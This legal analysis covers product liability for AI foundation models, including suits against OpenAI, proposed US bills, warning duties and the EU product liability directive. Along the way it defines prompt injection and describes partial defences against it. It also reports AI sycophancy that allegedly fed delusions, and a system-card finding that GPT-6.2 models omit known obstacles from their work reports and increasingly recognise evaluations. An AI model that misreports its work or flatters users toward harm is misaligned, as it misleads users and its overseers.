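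A design claim over the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 would be among the easiest to bring against an AI developer. OpenAI returned to an earlier version, so a safer alternative was clearly possible. A plaintiff would have a harder time attacking GPT-4o as first released, because there was no earlier GPT-4o to go back to. They would have to propose another design, such as one that gave less weight in training to whether users liked an answer, and show how it would have changed the conversation that led to the injury.

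The developer can argue that people enjoy a warm and encouraging assistant, and that a model which keeps contradicting its users will often be wrong. A jury should count these as real benefits, but give much less weight to any benefit that consists mainly of keeping people on the service longer. There is probably no clear line between encouragement and sycophancy, but a developer doesn't need one to fix the worst cases, such as agreeing with a user's delusion or approving a dangerous dose.

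### A failure with no complete fix: prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Developers can make this less common, but nobody has a complete fix.

The lack of a complete fix doesn't excuse a developer for leaving out partial ones, because section 2(b) covers designs that would have reduced a risk as well as those that would have removed it. The most useful partial fixes often limit what a manipulated model can do. If the refill assistant can't change a prescription without a pharmacist's approval, an injected instruction will usually do little harm. Approvals take up the pharmacist's time, so their benefit has to be weighed against that burden, as with the refusal rule. The balance may well favour requiring approval for changed prescriptions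 but not for changed delivery times.

Once a developer has taken reasonable measures, a person harmed by the remaining risk will usually lose under section 2(b). The section's commentary allows a court to find a product defective if it is so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell it, but courts very rarely do so, and a general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify because it has so many uses. The consumer-expectations test might help the injured person until the public learns to expect the problem.

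The law gives the developer a reason to adopt every cost-justified defence that an expert can describe to a jury, but not much reason to invent a new one. A developer that spends nothing on research into new defences may face no more liability than one that spends heavily and finds none.

### A failure that nobody predicted

When a failure mode surprises everyone, a negligence claim usually fails because the harm was not foreseeable. Section 2(b) is also limited to foreseeable risks. The scholars who have studied this problem most closely disagree about how to handle it.

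In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in 2027), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability. Courts already impose it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where serious risk remains however careful people are. Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way, since nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. A developer would then have to pay even if the plaintiff couldn't name anything the developer should have done differently. That would close the gap in the prompt injection case, because the developer would save money by finding a fix that no outside expert had thought of. The developer would also have a reason to delay releasing a system whose risks it didn't understand.

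Courts would have to stretch existing doctrine to treat training a foundation model as abnormally dangerous. Under the current Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk despite reasonable care and is not in common usage. The small number of companies that train foundation models may not be enough to show that training is uncommon, because the commentary treats power lines as common usage even though few companies run them. Harm from a missing dosage limit may also fall outside the doctrine, which covers only harm from the kind of danger that made the activity abnormal.

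Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes better account of benefits that the developer doesn't capture. Suppose nobody can fix the dosage failure. Long conversations earn the developer $40 million a year in profit and give pharmacies and patients another $100 million of value that they don't pay for. Under strict liability the developer owes $50 million a year, so it loses $10 million and withdraws the feature. Society loses a net benefit of $90 million a year. Under negligence the feature stays, and the ten patients injured each year bear the loss themselves.

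A defender of strict liability could answer that the developer should charge 2 cents more per conversation to cover the $10 million. That works when the benefits go to customers, but not when they spread to people who never pay the developer. In competitive markets, even paying customers may switch to a model whose maker faces fewer claims. But negligence makes ten patients bear the losses for everyone else's convenience, which also seems unfair.

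Ramakrishnan would address surprising failures with an inference from malfunction, which Section 3 of the Third Restatement already allows for products. If a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, a jury can infer that the car was defective without knowing which part broke, provided that such accidents ordinarily come from defects and this one was not caused solely by something else. Ramakrishnan's behavioral malfunction doctrine would extend this inference to negligence. It would cover clear breaches of legitimate safety expectations, as well as models that behave much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional tort.

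The pharmacy patient could probably use this inference, though the parties would dispute what it is legitimate to expect of the model. Human pharmacists also miss dosage limits. If they do so more than once in a million refills, the developer will argue that its model is already safer than the people it helps. The patient would answer that a computer shouldn't miss a limit stated in its instructions.

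The inference only allows the plaintiff's case to reach the jury. A developer could still win by showing that it ran a serious, well-designed search for failures, whereas under strict liability its diligence would be no defence. Testing therefore still gives the developer some protection.

The choice between these rules matters less for known defects than the size of the dispute suggests, because a failure is no longer a surprise once reports come in. If the developer takes three months to recognise the dosage problem, the patients injured before then lose about $12.5 million on average, and after that the ordinary design tests apply. Ramakrishnan's rule is probably good enough for failures like this. Weil's argument is much stronger where the first failure could be a catastrophe, because the developer may never get a second case in which to apply what it learned.

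### The suits against OpenAI

Courts will probably first apply these tests to foundation models in the suits against OpenAI. The complaints contain many allegations about known defects. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found ChatGPT defective.

Adam Raine's family calls his death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. If the family proves this, it will have a fairly concrete alternative design, because OpenAI already had a working detector and could have made it end the conversation or alert a person.

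OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, pointing out that its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide, as TechSpot reported.

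The misuse defence looks weak against the design claim, since *Barker* covers any reasonably foreseeable use, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to people in crisis because it expects them to use the product. Causation is a more serious problem for the family. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they show that a safeguard worked many times but also that the conversations continued afterwards.

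Raine is now one of twelve cases grouped as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, number 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped them in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raine family opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over.

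The plaintiffs' memorandum describes the alleged defects as features that fostered psychological dependency, including persistent memory, human-like displays of empathy, heightened sycophancy and constant prompting to continue. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) rightly warns that the memorandum is partisan. Five of the eight cases it discusses are over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

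Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers that MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reproduces. These allegations are so far unproven, but if the warnings exist and describe the behavior that harmed the plaintiffs, they would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the defect and could also support punitive damages.

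The proceeding has grown to 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (1 December 2026). The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when a 15-year-old expressed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, so the judge may have to decide whether product liability applies before the parties can argue about alternative designs. No trial date for the coordinated cases appears to have been announced.

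The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Its claims include defective design under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of a parallel suit in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. Courthouse News adds that he accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law". His ruling let the federal case go ahead but did not decide the design claims.

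In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if true, that may not answer a design claim, which depends on what OpenAI knew about the kind of failure. The gunman's decision to kill is a bigger obstacle for the plaintiff.

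On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. The states also allege that whistleblowers' accounts show OpenAI should know of dangers it is failing to mitigate.

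A state that sues over misleading statements probably doesn't have to describe a reasonable alternative design or prove what caused one person's injury. That makes these suits useful against failures that harm many people slightly. But the developer can respond by promising less, which costs less than fixing the product.

### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a bill in Congress, would make AI developers liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous or defective products. Its definition of an AI system includes software, so a developer could no longer avoid these claims by calling its model a service. Injured people could sue in federal court, individually or as a class, and so could the US Attorney General and state attorneys general.

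In the pharmacy example, the Act would direct most claims at the developer. The pharmacy's software firm would count as a developer only if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would dismiss the firm from the case, as long as the developer was a party, within the court's jurisdiction and solvent. If the patient couldn't recover damages from the developer, the firm would be liable in its place and could then seek reimbursement from it. The Act would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability.

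The patient would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. She could sue even if the injury happened before the Act passed. States could keep or adopt stronger protections. But a jury would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to demand retraining, a filter or a refusal rule. The Act would therefore help her most in reaching the right defendant and overcoming the argument over whether the model is a product or a service.

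Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It had not become law by early December 2026, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models.

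## When a warning is enough

A developer facing a design claim will often respond that it told people about the problem. A notice costs almost nothing, while the fix in the pharmacy example costs $20 million. If courts accept the notice as a complete defense, the developer will disclose the failure mode instead of fixing it.

### What a warning has to do

Under section 2(c) of the Third Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and it is not reasonably safe without them. An adequate warning identifies the danger, conveys how serious it is, explains how to avoid it, and reaches someone who can act on it in time.

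A warning's prominence also matters. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962), a 14-month-old child died after swallowing furniture polish. The label's fire warning was in large red letters, but its warning that the polish might be harmful if swallowed was in much less conspicuous type. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the makers because the jury could find that the second warning was easy to miss and did not convey that a small amount could kill.

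More warnings are not always better. In *Hood v. Ryobi* (1999), a man took the guards off a new saw despite several warnings, and the blade flew off and injured him. He argued that nobody had warned him the blade could fly off. The court ruled against him, partly because people stop reading labels that list every conceivable accident. An AI developer could make the same argument about a system card that already covers dozens of risks.

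Sellers don't have to warn about dangers that are obvious or generally known. Everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, as a developer will argue, but a patient can know this without suspecting that a model will drop a limit the pharmacy has just given it. Even an obvious danger doesn't usually defeat a design claim. In *Micallef v. Miehle* (1976), New York's highest court let a printer sue over an unguarded press although he knew it was dangerous.

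The patient also has to show that a better warning would have prevented her injury. Many states make this easier by presuming that people follow adequate warnings.

### Warning an expert instead of the patient

Drug makers usually have to warn the doctor rather than the patient. This "learned intermediary" rule assumes that the doctor weighs the risks for each patient and can explain them. A developer might argue that it should likewise only have to warn the pharmacist. That would be a fair argument if a pharmacist read every refill message before sending it, but if the assistant writes to patients directly, no professional is exercising judgment.

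The vaccine case *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968) is a close parallel. A man became paralysed after taking oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic, where no doctor assessed people individually. The Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer had to ensure that a warning reached the recipients themselves, even though the risk was only about one in a million. The pharmacy's model fails at the same rate, but only one failure in 50 causes a serious injury, so the developer could argue that its risk is too small to mention. The patient could answer that she can easily check the bottle once someone has told her to.

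A manufacturer may also have no duty to warn buyers who already understand the danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician inhaled toxic gas from heated refrigerant. California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn trained technicians of a hazard they should have known about.

The same court extended the idea to intermediaries in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), which is more relevant to foundation models. A supplier can meet its duty by adequately warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer that already knows the danger. Either way, the supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people downstream. The court considered how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned users itself.

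Special Electric had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, which knew a great deal about asbestos. Special Electric still lost, because the evidence didn't show that Johns-Manville knew how much more dangerous this type of asbestos was, or that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

Many integrators are in Johns-Manville's position. A large medical-software company with its own machine-learning staff knows that models lose track of instructions in long conversations, but it may not know how often this particular model drops a dosage limit. It handles 1% of the model's traffic, so it sees at most five cases a year. A small pharmacy chain that buys a finished assistant knows a lot about doses but may know nothing about models. Neither is sophisticated about this failure until the developer shares what it knows. Once the developer has given specific notice, it could reasonably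 rely on the software company to act, but less so on the pharmacy chain.

### Whether a warning excuses a bad design

A comment to section 402A of the Second Restatement allowed sellers to assume that people would read and follow a warning, and treated a product as not defective if it was safe when used as the warning directed. The Third Restatement rejects this. If a safer design is reasonable and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place, the maker has to adopt the safer design.

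*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998) applied the newer rule to a product with a very good warning. A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against exactly this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. A divided Texas Supreme Court still upheld liability, because a different design of the tyre's inner edge could have prevented the explosion. Massachusetts's highest court had taken a similar position in *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), a case about a garbage truck that crushed a worker's foot.

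Not every court goes this far. The injured man in *Hood* also lost his design claim, because he had altered the saw against clear instructions. A warning can also weaken a claim based on consumer expectations. Geistfeld proposes judging AI safeguards by the consumer expectations test, which would give developers more reason to disclose defects and less reason to repair them.

The pharmacy patient has a stronger case than the mechanic or the man with the saw, who could both have avoided injury by following the label. She can't tell from a message that a number is missing, so she can follow the warning only by checking every answer, which the assistant is supposed to save her from doing.

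European law leaves less room for the argument that a warning is enough. The preamble to the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe and that a producer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

### Three warnings in the pharmacy example

The developer could publish a line in its system card: "In long conversations, the model may lose track of earlier instructions." It could write to every integrator with the failure rate, the conditions that trigger the failure, and a workaround, such as checking each answer separately against the patient's record. Or it could require integrators to show patients a notice: "This assistant may leave out a dosage limit. Check the label before you take your medicine."

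We assume that nobody acts on the system card. We also assume that integrators with 60% of the traffic adopt the workaround, which catches 80% of failures and costs a cent per conversation, and that one patient in ten acts on the patient notice, with 5 million of them calling the pharmacy at $3 a call. The last column assumes the warning is no defence and injured patients recover 60% of their losses.

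| Warning | Cost to others | Harm prevented | Harm remaining | Developer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card line | none | none | $50 million | $30 million |
| Notice to integrators | $3 million | $24 million | $26 million | $15.6 million |
| Notice to patients | $15 million | $5 million | $45 million | $27 million |

If any of these warnings were a complete defence, the last column would be zero, and liability would give the developer no reason to spend $20 million on the fix. The developer would probably choose the line in the system card, which is the least likely to put off customers and does nothing for patients.

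If warnings are no defence, the developer will still fix the model after publishing the system card line or the patient notice, because it would otherwise owe more than $20 million a year. The notice to integrators prevents nearly half the harm, but it also cuts the developer's liability to less than the cost of the fix. The fix would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent the other $26 million of harm and save integrators the $3 million they spend on workarounds. The developer would have a financial reason to pay for it only if patients recovered at least about 77% of their losses.

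Notices to integrators are much better than silence and may be the best anyone can do while a fix is under development. But even when a notice helps, a court should consider whether the remaining harm justifies a repair.

The system card line is also the weakest of the three warnings in law. It gives no rate, consequences or remedy, and the patient will never read it. The notice to integrators would probably satisfy *Webb* for the medical-software company. The patient notice reaches the right person, but it costs $15 million to prevent $5 million of harm, mostly because people who received correct answers call to check them.

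### What OpenAI told integrators about GPT-6.2

A recent OpenAI disclosure shows how a developer can report a failure mode in its system card without listing it in the guide it writes for integrators. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 17 November, has a page headed "Blocker Deception", about models that hide what blocked their work. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the card's opening highlights is that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing.

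OpenAI clearly knew about this kind of failure when it released the models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its system card dated 7 October, includes a test with the same name.

OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to other firms through its API, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also published a prompting guide for those firms, which 新浪科技's *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026) describes in Chinese. The guide lists four ways in which GPT-6.2 Astra differs from earlier models: it writes shorter replies, may stop for confirmation when a task is unclear, writes better code, and needs a clear description of the visual style a user wants. The guide does not list omitted obstacles as a difference.

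The guide includes suggested instructions that may help. One has the model check its work against every requirement before declaring a task complete, and 新浪科技 recommends it for cases where the model can't finish a job and doesn't report this. Another has the model disclose its assumptions and pause when it meets a real obstacle. An integrator that copied both would have a partial workaround. It might not learn from the guide's list of differences that the problem had got worse, though it could have learned this from the system card.

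OpenAI gave a much clearer warning about a change to its API, which now discards the model's earlier reasoning if an integrator edits an earlier part of the conversation. The guide explains that answers may get worse and the model may repeat finished work, and that integrators can avoid this by leaving the earlier text alone. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) also highlights the change. A comparable notice about omissions would give the failure rate and how far the suggested instructions reduce it.

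Suppose an integrator's agent reports that it has updated a clinic's allergy records but doesn't mention a missing file, and a patient is hurt as a result. OpenAI could argue that a software company should read system cards and test its own agent. That argument is reasonable for a firm that builds coding tools but weaker for a clinic's scheduling vendor. The patient's lawyers would reply that OpenAI had measured the problem and could have added it to the guide's list of differences with almost no effort. OpenAI might point out that the guide already suggested instructions for checking work, but an integrator that didn't know about the problem might not have used them.

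If such instructions prevent most omissions, a better notice would be nearly as useful as a repair, because integrators can paste the instructions into their own products. Integrators would still need to test the result. Mowshowitz also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, so the omission rate may be lower in tests than in real work.

### Documentation as a duty

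Few developers volunteer the information integrators would need most. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, rated 13 companies' disclosures on a 100-point scale. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also changed the criteria and the set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects the models have. Evidence of 500 missing dosage limits would appear in that information. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well without fixing any defects.

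Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and from August 2026 the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

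The Act's minimum list for this documentation requires less than the general duty. It includes the model's intended tasks, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, and the technical means of integrating it, but not failure rates. The developer in the pharmacy example could state the maximum length of a conversation without stating how often the model loses track of a dosage limit during one. A regulator could fairly respond that nobody can understand the model's limitations without knowing about a failure the developer has measured.

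Article 53 doesn't require the developer to fix anything, and the AI Act gives the patient no claim for compensation. She might cite a breach of Article 53 in a product liability case, because the new directive presumes a defect when a product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Whether incomplete documentation would count as such a violation is uncertain.

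### Documentation as a shield

In the United States, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed to reward disclosure instead. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil liability for their models' errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and design specification, and give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes. The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure mode. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill appears not to have moved beyond committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

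The bill would give developers a strong reason to look for failures and report them quickly, which would discourage deliberate ignorance, but much less reason to fix them. If a pharmacist used the model to draft refill messages, the developer could document the missing dosage limits, decline to spend $20 million on a fix, and leave injured patients to sue the pharmacist. The patients' best argument would be that ignoring ten expected serious injuries a year is reckless when a fix costs less than the harm.

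The bill would probably not protect the developer when the assistant writes directly to patients, because no professional is using it. If the bill protected developers only while they were working on a reasonable fix, it would keep most of the incentive to disclose defects without letting developers disclose them instead of repairing them.

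## Duties after release: warning, updating and withdrawing a model

A developer may discover a failure mode only after thousands of integrators have built the model into their products. American law requires many sellers to warn about dangers they discover after a sale, but rarely requires them to recall the product. Courts developed this distinction for machines that buyers own and are expensive to track down. It suits a hosted model less well, because the developer still has the model on its servers.

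### Warning after the sale

Section 10 of the Third Restatement makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale, if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. The product need not have been defective when it was sold. A reasonable seller would warn if four conditions hold:

1. The product creates a substantial risk of injury or property damage, and the seller is aware of this or ought to be.
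2. The seller can identify the people who might need a warning, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The judge has to find evidence for all four before a jury may decide the claim.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state's highest court would adopt this rule. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Textron, the manufacturer, had put its only warning about riding on the back on the dashboard. In 2003, a lawyer for the family of someone who died in a similar fall had written to Textron asking for a warning on the back of the cars. A company lawyer asked for more details but apparently told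 nobody else at Textron. Textron argued that Jenks and the racetrack already knew the danger. The judge replied that section 10 depends on what a reasonable seller would assume about users, not on what a particular victim knew.

Some states are stricter. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) describes a case about Goodyear's K-rims, multi-piece wheel rims that could explode during tyre servicing. There were about 134 explosions in millions of tyre changes, and misuse explained many of them. Minnesota's Supreme Court still found a continuing duty to warn. Goodyear had known of the danger since the late 1950s, explosions usually killed or badly injured people, and the company kept selling tyres for the rims after it stopped making them. It had also begun to give warnings itself. But the court limited the duty to "special cases",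 and a federal court later found no such duty for a grain auger whose danger was visible and whose maker knew of only a handful of accidents. According to Bexis, Illinois rejects post-sale duties to warn altogether.

The pharmacy's missing dosage limits resemble the K-rims in that the danger is hidden and the developer is still in the business. The developer can also reach the integrators. OpenAI, for example, emails active users of a model when it announces the model's retirement, and it could send a safety notice the same way. A developer usually can't identify the patients, so its duty would mostly be to warn integrators. Its best argument is again that one serious injury per 50 million conversations is not a "substantial risk". Such injuries are far rarer than K-rim explosions, but sending an email is also a very small burden.

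### The narrow duty to recall

Section 11 of the Third Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive issued under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller has undertaken a recall voluntarily. In both cases, the plaintiff must also show that the seller failed to act as a reasonable person in carrying out the recall. Steenson explains that an agency's power to order a recall is not enough if the agency hasn't used it.

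The official commentary gives two reasons for keeping the duty narrow. Manufacturers regularly make their products safer and would face enormous costs if each improvement obliged them to recall everything they had already sold. Government agencies are also better than juries at gathering the data needed to decide whether a recall is worthwhile. Bexis collects decisions against a general duty to recall from more than thirty states, though many come from federal courts predicting what state courts would do.

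Michigan's Supreme Court gave another reason for rejecting a duty to recall in *Gregory v. Cincinnati* (1995). If a manufacturer should have known of a danger when it made the product, the injured person already has a design claim, and a duty to recall would only confuse the jury. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone hurt by a danger that nobody could have discovered until after the sale. Her design claim may fail because the danger was unforeseeable, and the manufacturer then owes her a warning at most. Many of a model's failure modes could leave injured people in this position.

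California leaves more room for recall claims than Bexis suggests. A standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), allows a jury to find a manufacturer negligent if it learned of a danger after the sale and a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or retrofitted the product. The instruction cites a 1972 case in which a manufacturer had told owners about safety problems with its equipment and offered to correct them for $500. The court thought a jury could still find the manufacturer negligent for not retrofitting the equipment. Bexis relies on *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), but that case concerned an over-the-counter medicine whose risks the FDA was still studying. The agency had decided that warnings were enough for the time being.

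Section 11 also gives developers an incentive not to start withdrawing a model, because only a developer that starts a withdrawal can be liable for doing it carelessly. The risk of ordinary design claims reduces this incentive, but mainly for defects that the developer should have known about at release.

### Hosted models and new versions

The cost argument against recalls mostly disappears when a developer hosts its model, because the developer doesn't have to find products or persuade owners to bring them in. One change on its servers can reach every patient. Car makers already carry out some recalls by software update, even though they don't own the cars. The argument that agencies should decide on recalls is less persuasive when no agency is responsible for doing so.

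Sharkey argues that developers who test their models before release and document the effort can't then "wipe their hands" of serious risks that emerge in use. She cites section 10 and compares developers with drug makers, who must revise a label as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard. Her comparison supports a duty to monitor and warn more than a duty to withdraw, which American courts have refused to impose even on drug makers.

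The pharmacy patient may do better to argue that her claim doesn't concern duties after a sale. A hosted model produces each answer on request, which makes access to it more like a lease than a sale, and the judge in *Jenks* had earlier predicted that New Hampshire would apply strict liability to companies that lease out defective products. On this view, the developer supplied a defective product on the day she was hurt, and section 11 doesn't apply. If the developer responded that hosted access is a service, she could still claim that it was careless in providing the service that day. Either way, the developer would struggle to limit its responsibility to what it knew at launch. American courts don't appear to have ruled on the question.

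Liability is simpler when the developer releases a new version. A developer that finds the dosage failure in March and leaves it in a version released in June has distributed a new product with a known defect, and a patient hurt by that version can bring an ordinary design defect claim. If the patient's pharmacy was still using the old version, the developer will argue that only the original release counts. That argument is weak if the developer kept charging for the old version after March.

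### Control under the European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through another firm. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market, but it loses that defence if the defect came later from software, updates or machine learning under its control. The directive also covers software that customers use through the cloud, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping a model's weights on its own servers.

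An update can count as a new product if it substantially modifies the original. Where no other safety law sets the criteria, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original functions, its compliance with safety requirements, or its risk profile. The modified product counts as released on the date of the change, even if the change resulted from an AI system's continuous learning. That date could determine which law applies, because the new directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 falls under the 1985 directive, but a later retraining that changed its risk profile would probably bring it under the new one.

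A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update. The patient would rely on Article 11 of the directive, which refers generally to updates needed to maintain safety, because the preamble concentrates on security updates and a forgotten dosage limit is not a security weakness. The directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but a developer that fails to supply one needed for safety can't defend itself by showing that the defect arose after release.

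The defence for undiscoverable defects is narrower than its American counterpart. The developer must prove that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the developer controlled the product. The developer's own knowledge doesn't matter. A developer controls a hosted model until retiring it, so if a researcher publishes a reliable way to trigger the failure before then, the developer could lose the defence for injuries after publication.

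The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. Courts presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in reasonably foreseeable use. If a product is defective and the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes, they presume that the defect caused it. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works inside. The developer can rebut these presumptions with evidence, such as logs showing that the model stated the limit.

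A developer's best defence might be that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing wrong advice about how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin did not make a newspaper defective. A developer could compare the refill message to that article. The patient would answer that her claim is about the software that dropped the number. She probably has the better argument, because the directive expressly covers AI systems.

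The patient would sue under national law, because each member state passes its own laws to implement a directive. The deadline for those laws is 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If her state misses the deadline, she can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

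### What each fix does to integrators

Many integrators choose a fixed version of a model, often identified by its date, because they have tested their product with it and don't want its behavior to change. This makes some fixes much less effective than they seem.

| Fix | Integrator on the latest version | Integrator on a fixed version | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Gets the older behavior back | No change | No change |
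| Filter | Some answers blocked | Some answers blocked | No change |
| Retraining | Gets the repaired model | Keeps the failure until it switches | Keep the failure until someone replaces them |
| Retirement | Must switch if its version is ending | Must switch and test again | No change |

A developer can place a filter between the model and the user, so the filter also reaches integrators that stay on a fixed version. That version can then start blocking answers without a change of name, so the developer should tell integrators about the filter. Releasing a retrained model as a new version avoids this surprise, but it only helps if integrators switch to it. The developer could instead replace the old weights under the old name, but integrators could then no longer rely on a fixed version staying the same.

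OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the results before switching. An integrator in the pharmacy example could find changes in tone or speed this way, but it would need about 3 million long conversations to have a good chance of seeing one missing dosage limit. It handles only 5 million a year, so it has to trust the developer's figures on whether the failure has been fixed.

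Giving customers time to prepare slows a model's retirement. Unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule, OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but as little as two weeks for previews. When a model is shut down, integrators' fine-tuned versions of it stop working too. From 6 January 2027 customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform, so some will have to rebuild their products in another way. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, in which case its failure modes would remain in their products.

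In the pharmacy example, six months' notice would lead to five more serious injuries and $25 million of harm if nothing else changed. The developer would do better to combine a temporary fix with a permanent one. Suppose retraining takes 13 weeks, and the developer can install the filter described earlier after one week. If the filter's yearly costs and benefits accrue evenly, it would prevent about $6.9 million of harm over the remaining 12 weeks at a cost of about $3.5 million. A developer could therefore be negligent for not installing a temporary fix, even while it was working on a permanent one.

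### Why nobody can call back downloaded weights

A developer that has released a model's weights can take down the download page, publish a repaired version and announce the problem, but it can't switch off the copies that other people already have. Those copies run without contacting the developer, and their owners can duplicate them or fine-tune them into new models with the same flaw. A licence could require users to install safety updates, but the developer could enforce it only if it knew who the users were.

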